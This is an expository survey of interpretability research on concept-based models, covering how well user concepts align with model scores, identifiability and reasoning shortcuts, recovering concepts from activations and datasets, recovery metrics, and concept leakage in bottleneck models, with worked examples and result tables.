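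Vague concepts cause a subtler problem, because the definitions assign a definite user's score to every input. In a long row of pictures, each very slightly redder than the one before, a person may see no difference between any two neighbours but still see that the last picture is redder than the first. If "no difference" meant equal scores, the first and last pictures would have the same score, so no set of scores would fit her judgements. The pairwise rule can handle this case if it applies only where she sees a difference. A model whose score rises steadily along the row then satisfies it. She can also decline to rank borderline cases, in which case the rule doesn't constrain the model's scores for them. More models therefore count as aligned with her concept when it is vaguer.

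Users can also be wrong. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues define what a word means to a user by what raises the word's score according to that user. If a doctor mistakes specks of dust for aneurysms, dust is part of what she means by "aneurysm", and an aligned model must also give dust a high score. Under this definition, she can never misapply her own word, which is the disjunction problem again, this time for a person.

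Most doctors would reject this description. By "aneurysm" they mean aneurysms, even though they sometimes mistake other things for them, and they would want the model's score to stay low for dust. Externalists can explain this because they think the word gets its meaning partly from other speakers and from aneurysms themselves. A definition of alignment could follow externalists by using the judgements the doctor would make on closer inspection, or those of a specialist. The model's scores would then sometimes surprise her, and she would predict its output less well than inference equivariance requires. Those surprises are why she would use the model for a second opinion. To predict its output for a dusty photograph, though, she would first have to learn where its use of "aneurysm" differs from hers.

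## When the training data determine which concepts are learned

Definitions of alignment describe what an aligned model is like, but not whether training would produce one. When nobody labels the concepts, a model's concept scores only have to lead to the right final labels, and quite different sets of concepts may do that equally well. The concepts are identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one set, apart from harmless differences. Example pictures pose a similar problem because they can fit several meanings at once, but here researchers can sometimes count the alternative solutions exactly or prove that there are none.

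### Which differences are harmless

Suppose that factors $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_d)$ determine an input $x = g(z)$, and that a network computes $d$ scores $f(x)$ from it. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) say that the network identifies the factors up to a class $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations if

$$f(g(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal{G}$$

The smaller the class, the more the data determine which concepts are learned. One example is an electrical circuit with four factors: temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$.

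| What may differ | Example of the scores | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | $(2T, -R, 0.5I, 3V)$ | None, once someone has matched scores to factors and noticed the minus sign |
| Order, and a curved scale for each factor | $(\tanh T, R^3, \sqrt[3]{I}, \sinh V)$ | Each score still tracks one factor, but equal steps in the score no longer mean equal steps in the factor |
| Any reversible linear mixture | Each score is a weighted sum of all four | No score stands for a single factor |

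The scores in the top two rows satisfy both conditions of the knobs game, D1 and D2. Those in the last row violate D1, although they contain exactly the same information.

Some theorems guarantee only that a model learns mixtures of the underlying concepts. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) considers many prediction tasks that all depend on the same few directions. If the tasks vary enough, they determine the subspace that these directions span, but they determine the directions themselves only up to a rotation within it. If that subspace were a plane containing colour and shape, a researcher could find the plane but couldn't tell from the data which line in it was the colour direction.

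### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut is a solution that predicts labels correctly while giving the concepts unintended meanings. Researchers have studied shortcuts mostly in neuro-symbolic systems, where a network scores the concepts and people supply the inference layer as a logical rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network's "red light" score also rises for pedestrians. The car still stops whenever it should, so training on the labels need not correct the score.

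The error doesn't matter to someone who needs only the decision, but for a photograph of a pedestrian on an empty road, the explanation "because of the red light" is false. The error becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would treat pedestrians in the road as red lights and drive on. A larger dataset wouldn't help, because the faulty network would get every label right even if the data contained every combination of lights and pedestrians.

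To state the condition exactly, let $c$ be the true concepts of an input, $\alpha(c)$ the concepts that the model assigns to it, and $\beta$ the inference layer. A relabelling $\alpha$ that changes at least one concept is a shortcut if

$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$$

for every combination $c$ in the training data. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, treat such relabellings as symmetries of the rule, like the swap of "pedestrian" and "red light", which leaves "pedestrian or red light" unchanged.

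The condition lets us count shortcuts if each input determines its concepts and the concepts determine the label. If $M$ combinations of concepts share a label, the model can map each of them to any of the $M$, in $M^M$ ways. For example, three combinations of pedestrian and red light mean "stop" and one means "go". Multiplying across the two labels gives $3^3 \times 1^1 = 27$ maps that fit the data perfectly, only one of which is right.

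### Two bits and their XOR

In the smallest instructive case, each image shows two bits, such as 01. The label is $y = c_1 \oplus c_2$ (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The inference layer is fixed as XOR, so the network learns only the two scores. It can score 00 and 11 each as either (0,0) or (1,1), since both give the label 0, and 01 and 10 each as either (0,1) or (1,0). Two choices for each of the four bit pairs give $2^4 = 16$ maps, all of which predict every label correctly.

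| What constrains the model | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 16 |
| Labels, plus concept labels for one, two or three of the pairs | 8, 4 or 2 |
| Labels, plus concept labels for all four pairs | 1 |
| Labels only, but the model scores each bit separately | 2 |
| The same, but the model also learns the inference layer | 4 |

Concept labels for the images of 00 fix how that pair is mapped but leave the other three pairs free. Each labelled pair halves the number of possible maps, so a single map remains only when all four pairs are labelled. The problem is much worse with three bits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), which introduced this way of counting, finds $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ maps in that case.

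Separate scoring is far more effective. A detector that receives only one bit can copy it, flip it or ignore it. If it ignores the bit, the model can't predict the label. If one detector copies and the other flips, XOR gives the opposite label every time. So if the model predicts the label correctly, either both bits are right or both are flipped.

A single labelled bit would break this tie. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) breaks such ties for handwritten digits with one labelled image per digit. A second task can also break the tie. If the model must also predict $c_1$ AND $c_2$, flipped scores turn 00 into (1,1), which gives 1 instead of 0. The tie exists because of a symmetry in XOR, which is addition modulo 2. Flipping both bits adds 2 to the sum, which changes nothing modulo 2. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026)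 finds such rotations in modular arithmetic more generally, even where the constraints connect all the concepts to each other.

Scoring concepts separately requires inputs that can be split into parts containing one concept each. An image of two bits printed side by side can be split down the middle, but a dashcam picture has no fixed regions for the traffic light and the pedestrian. A system could crop out each object and score it alone, but it could still label a cropped person as a red light.

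If the tie remains, a model can at least avoid overconfidence in its concepts. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf average a model's concept scores over all the symmetries of the rule. For an image of 01, this gives (0,1) and (1,0) equal probability. The label stays correct, and the user can tell that the two bits differ, which is all the model could have learned from the labels.

### Learning the concepts and the rule together

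Most concept bottleneck models learn their inference layer instead of receiving a rule, which allows more solutions. In the separately scored version of the XOR example, one detector may now copy its bit while the other flips, because the model can learn to output 1 when the scores match. That gives the four maps in the last row of the table. If the model scores both bits together, the number of solutions rises from 16 to 168. An inference layer that assigns the label 0 to $a$ of the four score pairs leaves $a$ destinations for each of 00 and 11, and $4-a$ for each of 01 and 10. Summed over all possible layers, this gives

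$$\sum_{a=1}^{3} \binom{4}{a}\, a^2 (4-a)^2 = 36 + 96 + 36 = 168$$

Whether a flipped bit does any harm depends on when someone names it. If the name "first bit is 1" was there before training, a flipped score is wrong. If the scores are anonymous and a researcher compares them with annotated images afterwards, she writes "first bit is 0" next to the flipped one, and nothing is lost. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, define "intended semantics" with this second situation in mind. The model must satisfy

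$$\alpha(c) = \psi(P c), \qquad \beta(s) = \beta^*\big(P^{-1}\psi^{-1}(s)\big)$$

where $P$ reorders the concepts, $\psi$ renames the values of each concept one-to-one, $s$ stands for the learned scores, and $\beta^*$ is the correct inference layer. So the learned layer must undo whatever reordering and renaming the detectors introduced. Of the 168 solutions, eight qualify (two orders, times four choices of which bits to flip), and the other 160 are joint reasoning shortcuts. The definition is more lenient than D2 for concepts with many values, since it accepts a scrambled scale of sizes as long as the inference layer unscrambles it.

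Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model with the best possible fit to the labels has the intended semantics under four conditions:

- Each input determines its true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The inference layer is "peaked", which means that hedging between two combinations of concepts with different labels never makes a label more probable than committing to one of them.
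- The task has no joint shortcuts among the solutions that assign each input definite concepts.

Only the last condition is hard to meet in the experiments, which use three tasks. In MNIST-Add, the model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits, and this task provably has no shortcuts. The reason is clear if the rule is fixed and the same detector reads both images, because two identical digits that sum to 14 must be sevens. In MNIST-SumParity, the model predicts whether the sum is odd, so it can confuse one odd digit with another and still answer correctly. In the third task, the model sorts rendered scenes from the Clevr dataset into three classes by a logical formula about their objects. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, for a bottleneck without concept labels and for DeepProbLog, a system that received the correct rule.

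| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Inference layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add | Bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-Add | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given |
| MNIST-SumParity | Bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| MNIST-SumParity | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | given |
| Clevr | Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | given |

The results followed the pattern the theory predicted. Training on labels alone recovered the digits almost perfectly when the task had no shortcuts. When the task had many, the models learned some of them, even with the correct rule.

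Another experiment shows that a joint shortcut can fail on new data. Bortolotti and colleagues left every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one out of the training set. A model can fit the remaining pairs by encoding each odd digit as 1 and each even digit as 0, then subtracting the second number from the first. This gives −1 instead of 1 on the missing pairs. The bottleneck scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the others, which is far worse than guessing.

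They then trained the model with concept labels for every example, but the score on the missing pairs rose only to 0.40, since correct concepts don't ensure that the model combines them correctly. The score reached 0.97 when they also trained the inference layer directly on true concepts and their labels. They also tried remedies that need no concept labels, rewarding the model for reconstructing its input, for spreading its predictions over all concept values, and for giving similar scores to altered copies of an image. On MNIST-SumParity, none of these improved the concepts or the inference layer, even in combination. Comparing altered copies did stop the model from merging different digits into one concept, but a model can keep all ten digits apart and still assign them the wrong values.

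These results are most serious for models that have to find their own concepts. The original bottleneck models had concept annotations for every training image, which rule out wrong maps from true to learned concepts wherever the annotations are correct. Label-free bottlenecks are in between because they get their concept scores from a model such as CLIP, and any mistakes in those scores carry over to the learned concepts.

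### Recovering concepts from activations

Theorems about post-hoc methods start from activations instead of labels. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, assume that the activations $e$ are a linear mixture of the true factors, $e = Dz$. They ask when a method that never sees concept labels will find a matrix $M$ with

$$Me = PSz$$

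where $P$ reorders the factors and $S$ rescales them. Two classical methods already do this under strict assumptions. Principal component analysis looks for perpendicular directions with uncorrelated scores. It recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, vary by unequal amounts and lie along perpendicular directions in the activations. Independent component analysis looks for statistically independent scores. It allows any reversible mixture, but requires independent factors, of which at most one may have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

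Two factors are enough to show why Gaussians are an exception. Let $u = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent Gaussians with equal variance, so are $u$ and $v$, and the true pair can't be distinguished from the mixed one using the data alone. Suppose instead that each factor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, say for "striped" and "high-contrast". The mixtures are still uncorrelated, but $u$ is zero exactly when $v$ isn't, so they depend on each other. A search for independent factors will therefore reject the mixtures and find the original concepts.

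In real photographs, though, stripes and contrast tend to occur together, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Leemann and colleagues found a similar case in a standard image classifier that misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Most images in the jack-o'-lantern class had dark backgrounds. An explanation that attributes the error to darkness is useful only if the method can separate darkness from jack-o'-lanterns.

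For dependent concepts, they replace the assumption about statistics with one about how pictures change. If each factor affects its own set of pixels, as a bird's head and wings do, it is enough to find directions in the activations whose gradients point to separate pixels. This works for any distribution of the factors, but the network must encode them linearly and not respond to changes in the picture that no factor could cause. Stripes and contrast on the same coat fail the condition of separate pixels too, because they alter the same ones.

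A weaker condition lets factors affect the same pixels as long as the effects of any two factors are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their effects on each pixel add up to zero. The relative strengths of the effects must then also differ between at least two images. Otherwise a method couldn't distinguish a sky divided into left and right from one divided into upper and lower.

On two artificial datasets that each satisfied only one of the conditions, each method recovered the factors perfectly where its own condition held and failed where it didn't. The results were more modest on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered objects, where Leemann and colleagues made pairs of factors such as orientation and size correlate. The method based on separate pixels did best in 11 of 12 comparisons. Its largest gain over the network's original axes was from 0.50 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means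 that each direction predicts exactly one factor, but most of its gains were 10% or less. On a classifier trained with independent factors, it scored 0.37 and independent component analysis scored 0.65. With the strongest correlation they tested, it scored 0.44 and independent component analysis scored 0.41. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases don't strictly satisfy the conditions, and nobody can fully check them without access to the process that generated the pictures.

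### Recovering concepts from several datasets

Differences between datasets can take the place of assumptions about independence. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, treat a basic concept as a direction $a$ in a hidden space, where $a \cdot z$ says how far the concept applies to an input with hidden representation $z$. They start with a general dataset and add filtered ones, for example only pictures of dark red objects. The filter is noisy: it keeps pictures for which $a \cdot z$ plus some Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ equals a chosen value $b$. If $p$ is the distribution of the general dataset and $p_C$ that of the filtered one, then

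$$\ln p_C(z) - \ln p(z) = -\frac{(a \cdot z)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{b\,(a \cdot z)}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The unknown distribution $p$ would be very hard to model, but the comparison requires only the difference, which depends on the concept alone. A classifier that learns to tell filtered pictures from unfiltered ones in effect estimates this difference.

One such comparison isn't enough, so the theorem requires variety. The concepts must be linearly independent, the filters must use sufficiently different combinations and values, and for any two concepts some dataset must select for one without selecting for the other. Under these conditions, the data determine each basic concept's score up to order, scale and a constant shift, but they determine the hidden space only up to a linear map. For $n$ concepts, $n+2$ datasets are typically enough, so recovering five concepts from a hidden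 space with 1,000 dimensions takes about seven datasets. Earlier theorems about reconstructing the whole space would require about 1,000.

The collection of zebras and foggy mornings fails the last requirement because it was selected for stripes and contrast at once. A dataset selected for stripes regardless of contrast would meet the requirement, even if most of its pictures had high contrast, because the comparison cancels correlations that are also present in the general dataset. The cancellation works only if the correlation is imperfect. If contrast were an exact function of stripes, $p$ would not have the density over the hidden space that the theorem assumes.

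Rajendran and colleagues confirmed the result on synthetic data with two to four concepts. They also used the theory to steer LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, towards truthful answers. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, while an existing method reached 28.8%. The steering experiment assumes that the model represents truth linearly, so it doesn't test whether the theorem's conditions hold in a language model.

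Later work relaxes the assumptions or generalises the argument. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) drops assumptions about particular functional forms and relies on diversity among classes, by analogy with how people learn through comparison. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that several earlier theorems depend on the same quantity,

$$\log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0)$$

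which compares how likely the concepts $c$ are under a condition $a$ and under a reference condition $a_0$. Rajendran and colleagues' log-ratio has this form. Two models that agree on all the observed conditions can differ only by a transformation of the concepts that preserves these comparisons. They will also agree on a new condition exactly when the transformation preserves the comparison for that condition. For example, if the effects of two conditions simply add up in both models, agreement on each condition alone extends to the two together. If the conditions can interact, it may not.

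### How to measure recovery

Researchers usually check such theorems on synthetic data, where they know the true factors, using a metric that runs from 0 to 1. Joshi and colleagues show that the common metrics can give high values to failures and low values to successes. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each factor with one learned score and averages the correlations. $R^2$ measures how well a simple predictor reconstructs the factors from all the learned scores. DCI-D measures whether each score helps predict only one factor.

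MCC is misleading when the factors correlate. Take two factors with equal variance and the mixed scores $z_1 + 0.9z_2$ and $0.9z_1 + z_2$. If the factors are independent, MCC is 0.74, low enough to reveal the mixing. If their correlation is 0.9, MCC rises to 0.98, although the scores mix them exactly as before. MCC therefore overstates how well the scores separate stripes from contrast in the kind of data where a model can most easily confuse them. Correlated factors can instead lower DCI-D, even for scores that separate them perfectly.

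MCC can also be 1.0 for a network that has kept only one of ten factors, because it is calculated only from the paired scores. Conversely, MCC falls if a network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, because neither matches the angle alone, even though together they determine it. $R^2$ avoids most of these problems, but it doesn't distinguish a clean recovery from a linear mixture. In one of Rajendran and colleagues' tests with three concepts, $R^2$ was 0.99 and MCC was 0.86. The scores evidently contained the information, but they may still have mixed the concepts a little.

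Joshi and colleagues also tried a null baseline, a deliberately uninformative version of a method that a real result must beat. In the most striking case, random scores with no relation to the factors reached an MCC of 0.83. They blame a high ratio of scores to samples and advise against MCC when the ratio exceeds about 0.1. Their own approximation points to a more complicated rule. For $m$ scores and $n$ samples, it puts the MCC of pure noise at roughly

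$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{n}}$$

For 4,096 scores and 8,192 samples, this is below 0.05, even though the ratio of scores to samples is 0.5, the same as in the case that produced 0.83. The number of samples therefore seems to matter more than the ratio. Running the null baseline avoids having to choose a rule. The study used artificial scores built to isolate each flaw and didn't cover yes-or-no concepts, so how often trained networks have these problems remains open.

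### Which evidence supports which claim

Nobody can look up the true factors of a commercial language model, so claims about its concepts rest on experiments. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* sorts the evidence by computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, such as a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request. The middle rung covers interventions, such as an edit to the activations that makes refusals more frequent. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused this particular request if one activation had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one, so a successful probe and a successful edit together don't show that researchers have found the mechanism of refusal.

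The paper includes a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 publications, about half of which could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The raters assigned rungs partly by verbs such as "encodes", which may just be a convention of the field, so the survey measures loose wording better than mistaken belief.

The ladder works well for questions about what a prediction depends on, but it is less helpful for questions about what a state means. In the XOR model with both bits flipped, overwriting the first score changes the label exactly as it would in a correct model, and the same is true of every other edit to the scores and every counterfactual about a single image. A researcher could collect perfect evidence on all three rungs about how the scores affect the label and still not know that the scores are flipped, even though one labelled image would be enough to find out.

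According to the paper, a gap in identification can remain even on the right rung, because what researchers can identify depends on which variations they observe. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts can separate a sentiment direction from a topic direction. The paper compares this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

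Some researchers reply that a method needs no such guarantee if it works on well-chosen practical tasks. The bottleneck that fell from 0.99 to 0.01 is a good argument against relying on that, since its training task gave no hint of the failure. Theorems don't remove the uncertainty either, because they depend on assumptions, such as linear encoding or sufficient variety in the data, that are often just as hard to verify in a trained model. But they do give researchers something specific to check. For example, someone who wants to claim a sentiment direction knows to look for texts in which sentiment changes and topic doesn't.

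Some uses need a weaker guarantee than others. According to the paper, a linear mixture of concepts is enough for a yes-or-no classifier, and steering may need only the right group of directions, but editing a single item of knowledge requires separate concepts. An explanation that assigns one word to each score also requires separate concepts.

### Identified factors without names

A model can identify a factor that people have no word for. The theorems guarantee a match between a model's scores and the factors that produced the data, whether or not anyone has thought of those factors. Even when people have the words, the data may fit different vocabularies equally well. In Joshi and colleagues' circuit, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so a network that recovers only temperature and current has lost no information. But a technician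 who thinks in volts won't find a score for voltage, and someone who has never heard of resistance couldn't name a score for it if the network had one.

Naming an identified factor requires further evidence and again raises the problems of choosing a label from a list. Leemann and colleagues extracted 30 directions from a bird classifier and compared them with the dataset's annotated attributes. One direction ran from black birds to white ones and matched "primary color: white" well, but that match came from the annotations rather than the theorem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* suggests that people may sometimes have to coin a new word for what they find, and warns that they may overlook structure that matters to a model if they look only for changes they already recognise.

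A network can also learn a familiar concept that the training data did not uniquely determine. In MNIST-SumParity, a detector that merges all the odd digits scores very low on digit recognition. "Odd" still accurately describes what it detects, although labelling its output "7" would be wrong.

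## Concepts that carry information beyond their name

A score can predict its concept correctly every time and still carry information beyond that concept, which is called leakage. Suppose a concept bottleneck model sorts photographs of cats and dogs, and one of its scores is called "tail". Every animal in the data has a tail, and the model scores "tail" at 0.99 for every dog and 0.95 for every cat. Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But an inference layer that predicts "dog" above 0.97 and "cat" below it also gets every species right. If half the photographs show dogs, the species amounts to one bit of information. The score carries all of that bit, even though the true concept carries none of it because its value is always yes.

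Suppose a model explains its answer as "cat, because of the tail" and gives the tail concept a score of 0.95. A user can see that the cat has a tail, so she raises the score to 1, and the model changes its answer to "dog". This shows that the score stands for more than having a tail, because otherwise confirming that the tail is there would not change the answer.

Joint training rewards this behaviour. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the score for cats from 0.99 to 0.95 adds about 0.02 to the average concept loss, while the label loss can fall from 0.69, the value for guessing, to almost zero. Weighting the concept loss more heavily doesn't remove the incentive, because the model can shrink the gap to 0.990 against 0.989 and make the inference layer steeper.

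### The experiments of 2021

Two older studies showed that real models do this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used the knee x-rays from the original bottleneck paper but gave each model only one of the ten clinical concepts. It compared these models with an oracle, a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. The oracle's error on the osteoarthritis grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten concepts. So a score named after a single clinical finding carried most of the information about the grade that a model could extract from the x-ray.

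Margeloiu and colleagues suggest training the two parts of the model independently, so that the concept scores can't adapt to the label. This may not fully solve the problem, because when they trained the concept score first and then fitted the inference layer to its output, the model still beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied this second route in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained detectors for "is a four" and "is a five" on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so the true answer was always no, just as it is always yes for the tails. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether a digit was odd or even, and was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It could do this because a score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's decision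 boundary, and so preserves some information about where the image lies among all the others. The "four" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

These detectors were trained without examples of their concepts, so their names arguably never applied. A second experiment avoids this problem. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that was "yes" if at least two of them held, then trained a bottleneck with only two of the concepts. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because the label still depends on the third concept in half of all cases. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each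 of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

Giving the model an extra, unnamed score for the missing concept didn't help, because that score often failed to capture the concept and sometimes captured the named ones. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated didn't help either, since uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore warn that even if a score called "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, this isn't evidence that tremors predict it.

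An obvious remedy is to round every score to yes or no. In the tail example, 0.99 and 0.95 both become 1, so the score no longer distinguishes the species. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label. A model with unrounded scores still classified accurately, and rounding lowered its accuracy to about 0.5, as expected with uninformative concepts. Mistakes can still leak information, though. If a detector misses the tail of one cat in ten but never misses a dog's, "no tail" always means "cat", which leaks about 0.05 bits per photograph. An inference layer trained only on true concepts can't learn to exploit this.

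### Leakage from the label and from other concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage of information about the label from leakage of information about other concepts. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the label. The first kind occurs if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

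and the second if, for some other concept $C_j$,

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, as before. The right-hand sides are there because a concept may legitimately predict other things. Striped pictures often have high contrast, so even a perfect "striped" score tells a user something about contrast.

One concept's score can leak information about both the label and another concept. Parisini and colleagues trained models on a label that is "yes" if either of two concepts holds. When the concept annotations had little weight in training, the first concept's scores were distributed more like the label than like the concept. As an invented extreme case, suppose the first score is 1 if its own concept holds, 0.4 if only the second concept does, and 0 if neither does. Rounded to 0 or 1, this score always matches its concept. If the two concepts are independent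 and each holds half the time, the first concept carries 0.31 bits about the label, but its score carries the full 0.81 bits. The score also carries half a bit about the second concept, while the first concept itself carries none.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage differently, as the information that the scores add once all the true concepts are known:

$$I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C)$$

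The conditional measure gives one bit for the tail score, the same as before. It gives zero for the invented score with values 1, 0.4 and 0, because the two true concepts already determine the label. So the inequalities detect a score that carries information beyond its own name, while the conditional measure detects only scores that carry information beyond the whole list of names. An explanation that attaches one word to each score needs the stricter standard of the inequalities.

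A concept that carries information missing from the whole concept list can be more dangerous than one that carries information about another listed concept. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. During training, the model may encode information about spread in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly also change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend a treatment.

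### What zero leakage proves

Marconato and colleagues train a model to score the shape and size of a white figure that is always in the centre of the image. They then move the figures and label each one by whether it is closer to the top-right or the bottom-left corner. This label depends only on position, which isn't one of the concepts, so the scores should not help predict it. Leakage, $\Lambda$, is the difference in average log-likelihood between the best predictor that uses the scores and the best one that ignores them. The definition assumes that the excluded factors are set directly, regardless of shape and size, so that ordinary correlations don't affect the result.

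$\Lambda$ is provably zero if the scores contain no information about the excluded factors. Aligned scores meet this condition because, under D1, a score changes only when its own concept changes. The tail score violates D1 because it changes with the species.

The paper also argues in the other direction, from zero leakage to the absence of any information about the excluded factors. That step is wrong. Write $M$ for the scores and $G$ for the excluded factors. The argument uses the lower bound $I(M;Y) \le \Lambda$ and then cites the data-processing inequality for the claim that $I(M;Y) \ge I(M;G)$. But the data-processing inequality states that processing can't add information. The label depends on the scores' input only through $G$, so the scores can't carry more information about the label than about $G$:

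$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;G)$$

The preprint has the inequality the wrong way round, and in the published version Marconato and colleagues repeat the step unchanged.

The conclusion can fail in their own example. Suppose the figures are spread evenly over the image, and the "size" score leaks how far a figure lies along the diagonal from the top-left corner to the bottom-right one. Whatever that distance is, the figure is equally likely to be closer to the top-right corner or to the bottom-left one. The leaked information doesn't help with the label, so $\Lambda$ is zero even though the "size" score contains a good deal of information about position.

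The theorem that aligned concepts don't leak still holds, because it follows from the correct direction of the inequality. But a leakage test with one label can only show that the scores don't help predict that label. To show that the "size" score contains no information about position, a researcher would have to try to predict position from that score.

### Why training leaves the extra information in

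Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a score for containing everything about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. A score with enough precision could in principle encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective perfectly.

Their remedy adds the missing penalty, which reduces $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that score $Z_j$ carries about the input $X$ beyond concept $C_j$. A small extra component predicts each score from the true value of its concept, and training penalises the difference between the score and this prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are 3 and −3, so every animal with a tail should get the same score. The model also adds random noise to its scores, which makes tiny differences, such as that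 between 0.990 and 0.989, useless.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some factors that matter for the label out of the list of concepts. They then estimated what percentage of the uncertainty about those factors the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed. The table shows these percentages for an ordinary bottleneck and for their model at its strongest penalty.

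| Dataset | Leaked share, ordinary | Leaked share, with penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects in controlled scenes) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

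In the first two rows, the listed concepts carry little information about the label, so the ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy must have come from information outside its list. The ordinary scores also carried information about factors irrelevant to the label, such as orientation in Shapes3D, where they accounted for 20.6% of the uncertainty. The penalty removed all of this irrelevant information.

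It was much less effective on photographs, removing only about 5% of the leaked information on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for such varied data. One likely reason is that the detectors still get about 15% of the CIFAR-10 concepts wrong, and both their errors and their uncertainty depend on the rest of the picture.

They also found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck can increase its errors. Such corrections commonly set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of its observed values if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. In the tail example, the 95th percentile is 0.99, which is a dog's score, so confirming that a cat has a tail makes the model classify the cat as a dog.

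Another proposal limits which scores can affect which labels. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer draw a graph in which, for instance, "T-shirt" depends on "tops" but not on "shoes". This prevents the model from using a "shoes" score to recognise T-shirts. The graph doesn't limit what information the "tops" score carries, so that score could still distinguish T-shirts from pullovers.

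### How to measure leakage

The mutual information in these definitions is hard to estimate for scores with many possible values, so researchers also use simpler tests. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how far a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible with the true concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes two more tests. The first is to retrain the model after shuffling the concept annotations among the training images, so that they carry no information about the images or labels. The second is to replace the model's scores with the true concepts and check whether accuracy drops.

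| Test | Sign of leakage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict other concepts from one score | The score predicts them better than its own concept does | Information about anything nobody annotated |
| Average extra information per score | The average is above zero | One bad score among many good ones |
| Surplus accuracy | The model beats the best predictor based on true concepts | Leakage that only compensates for wrong concept scores |
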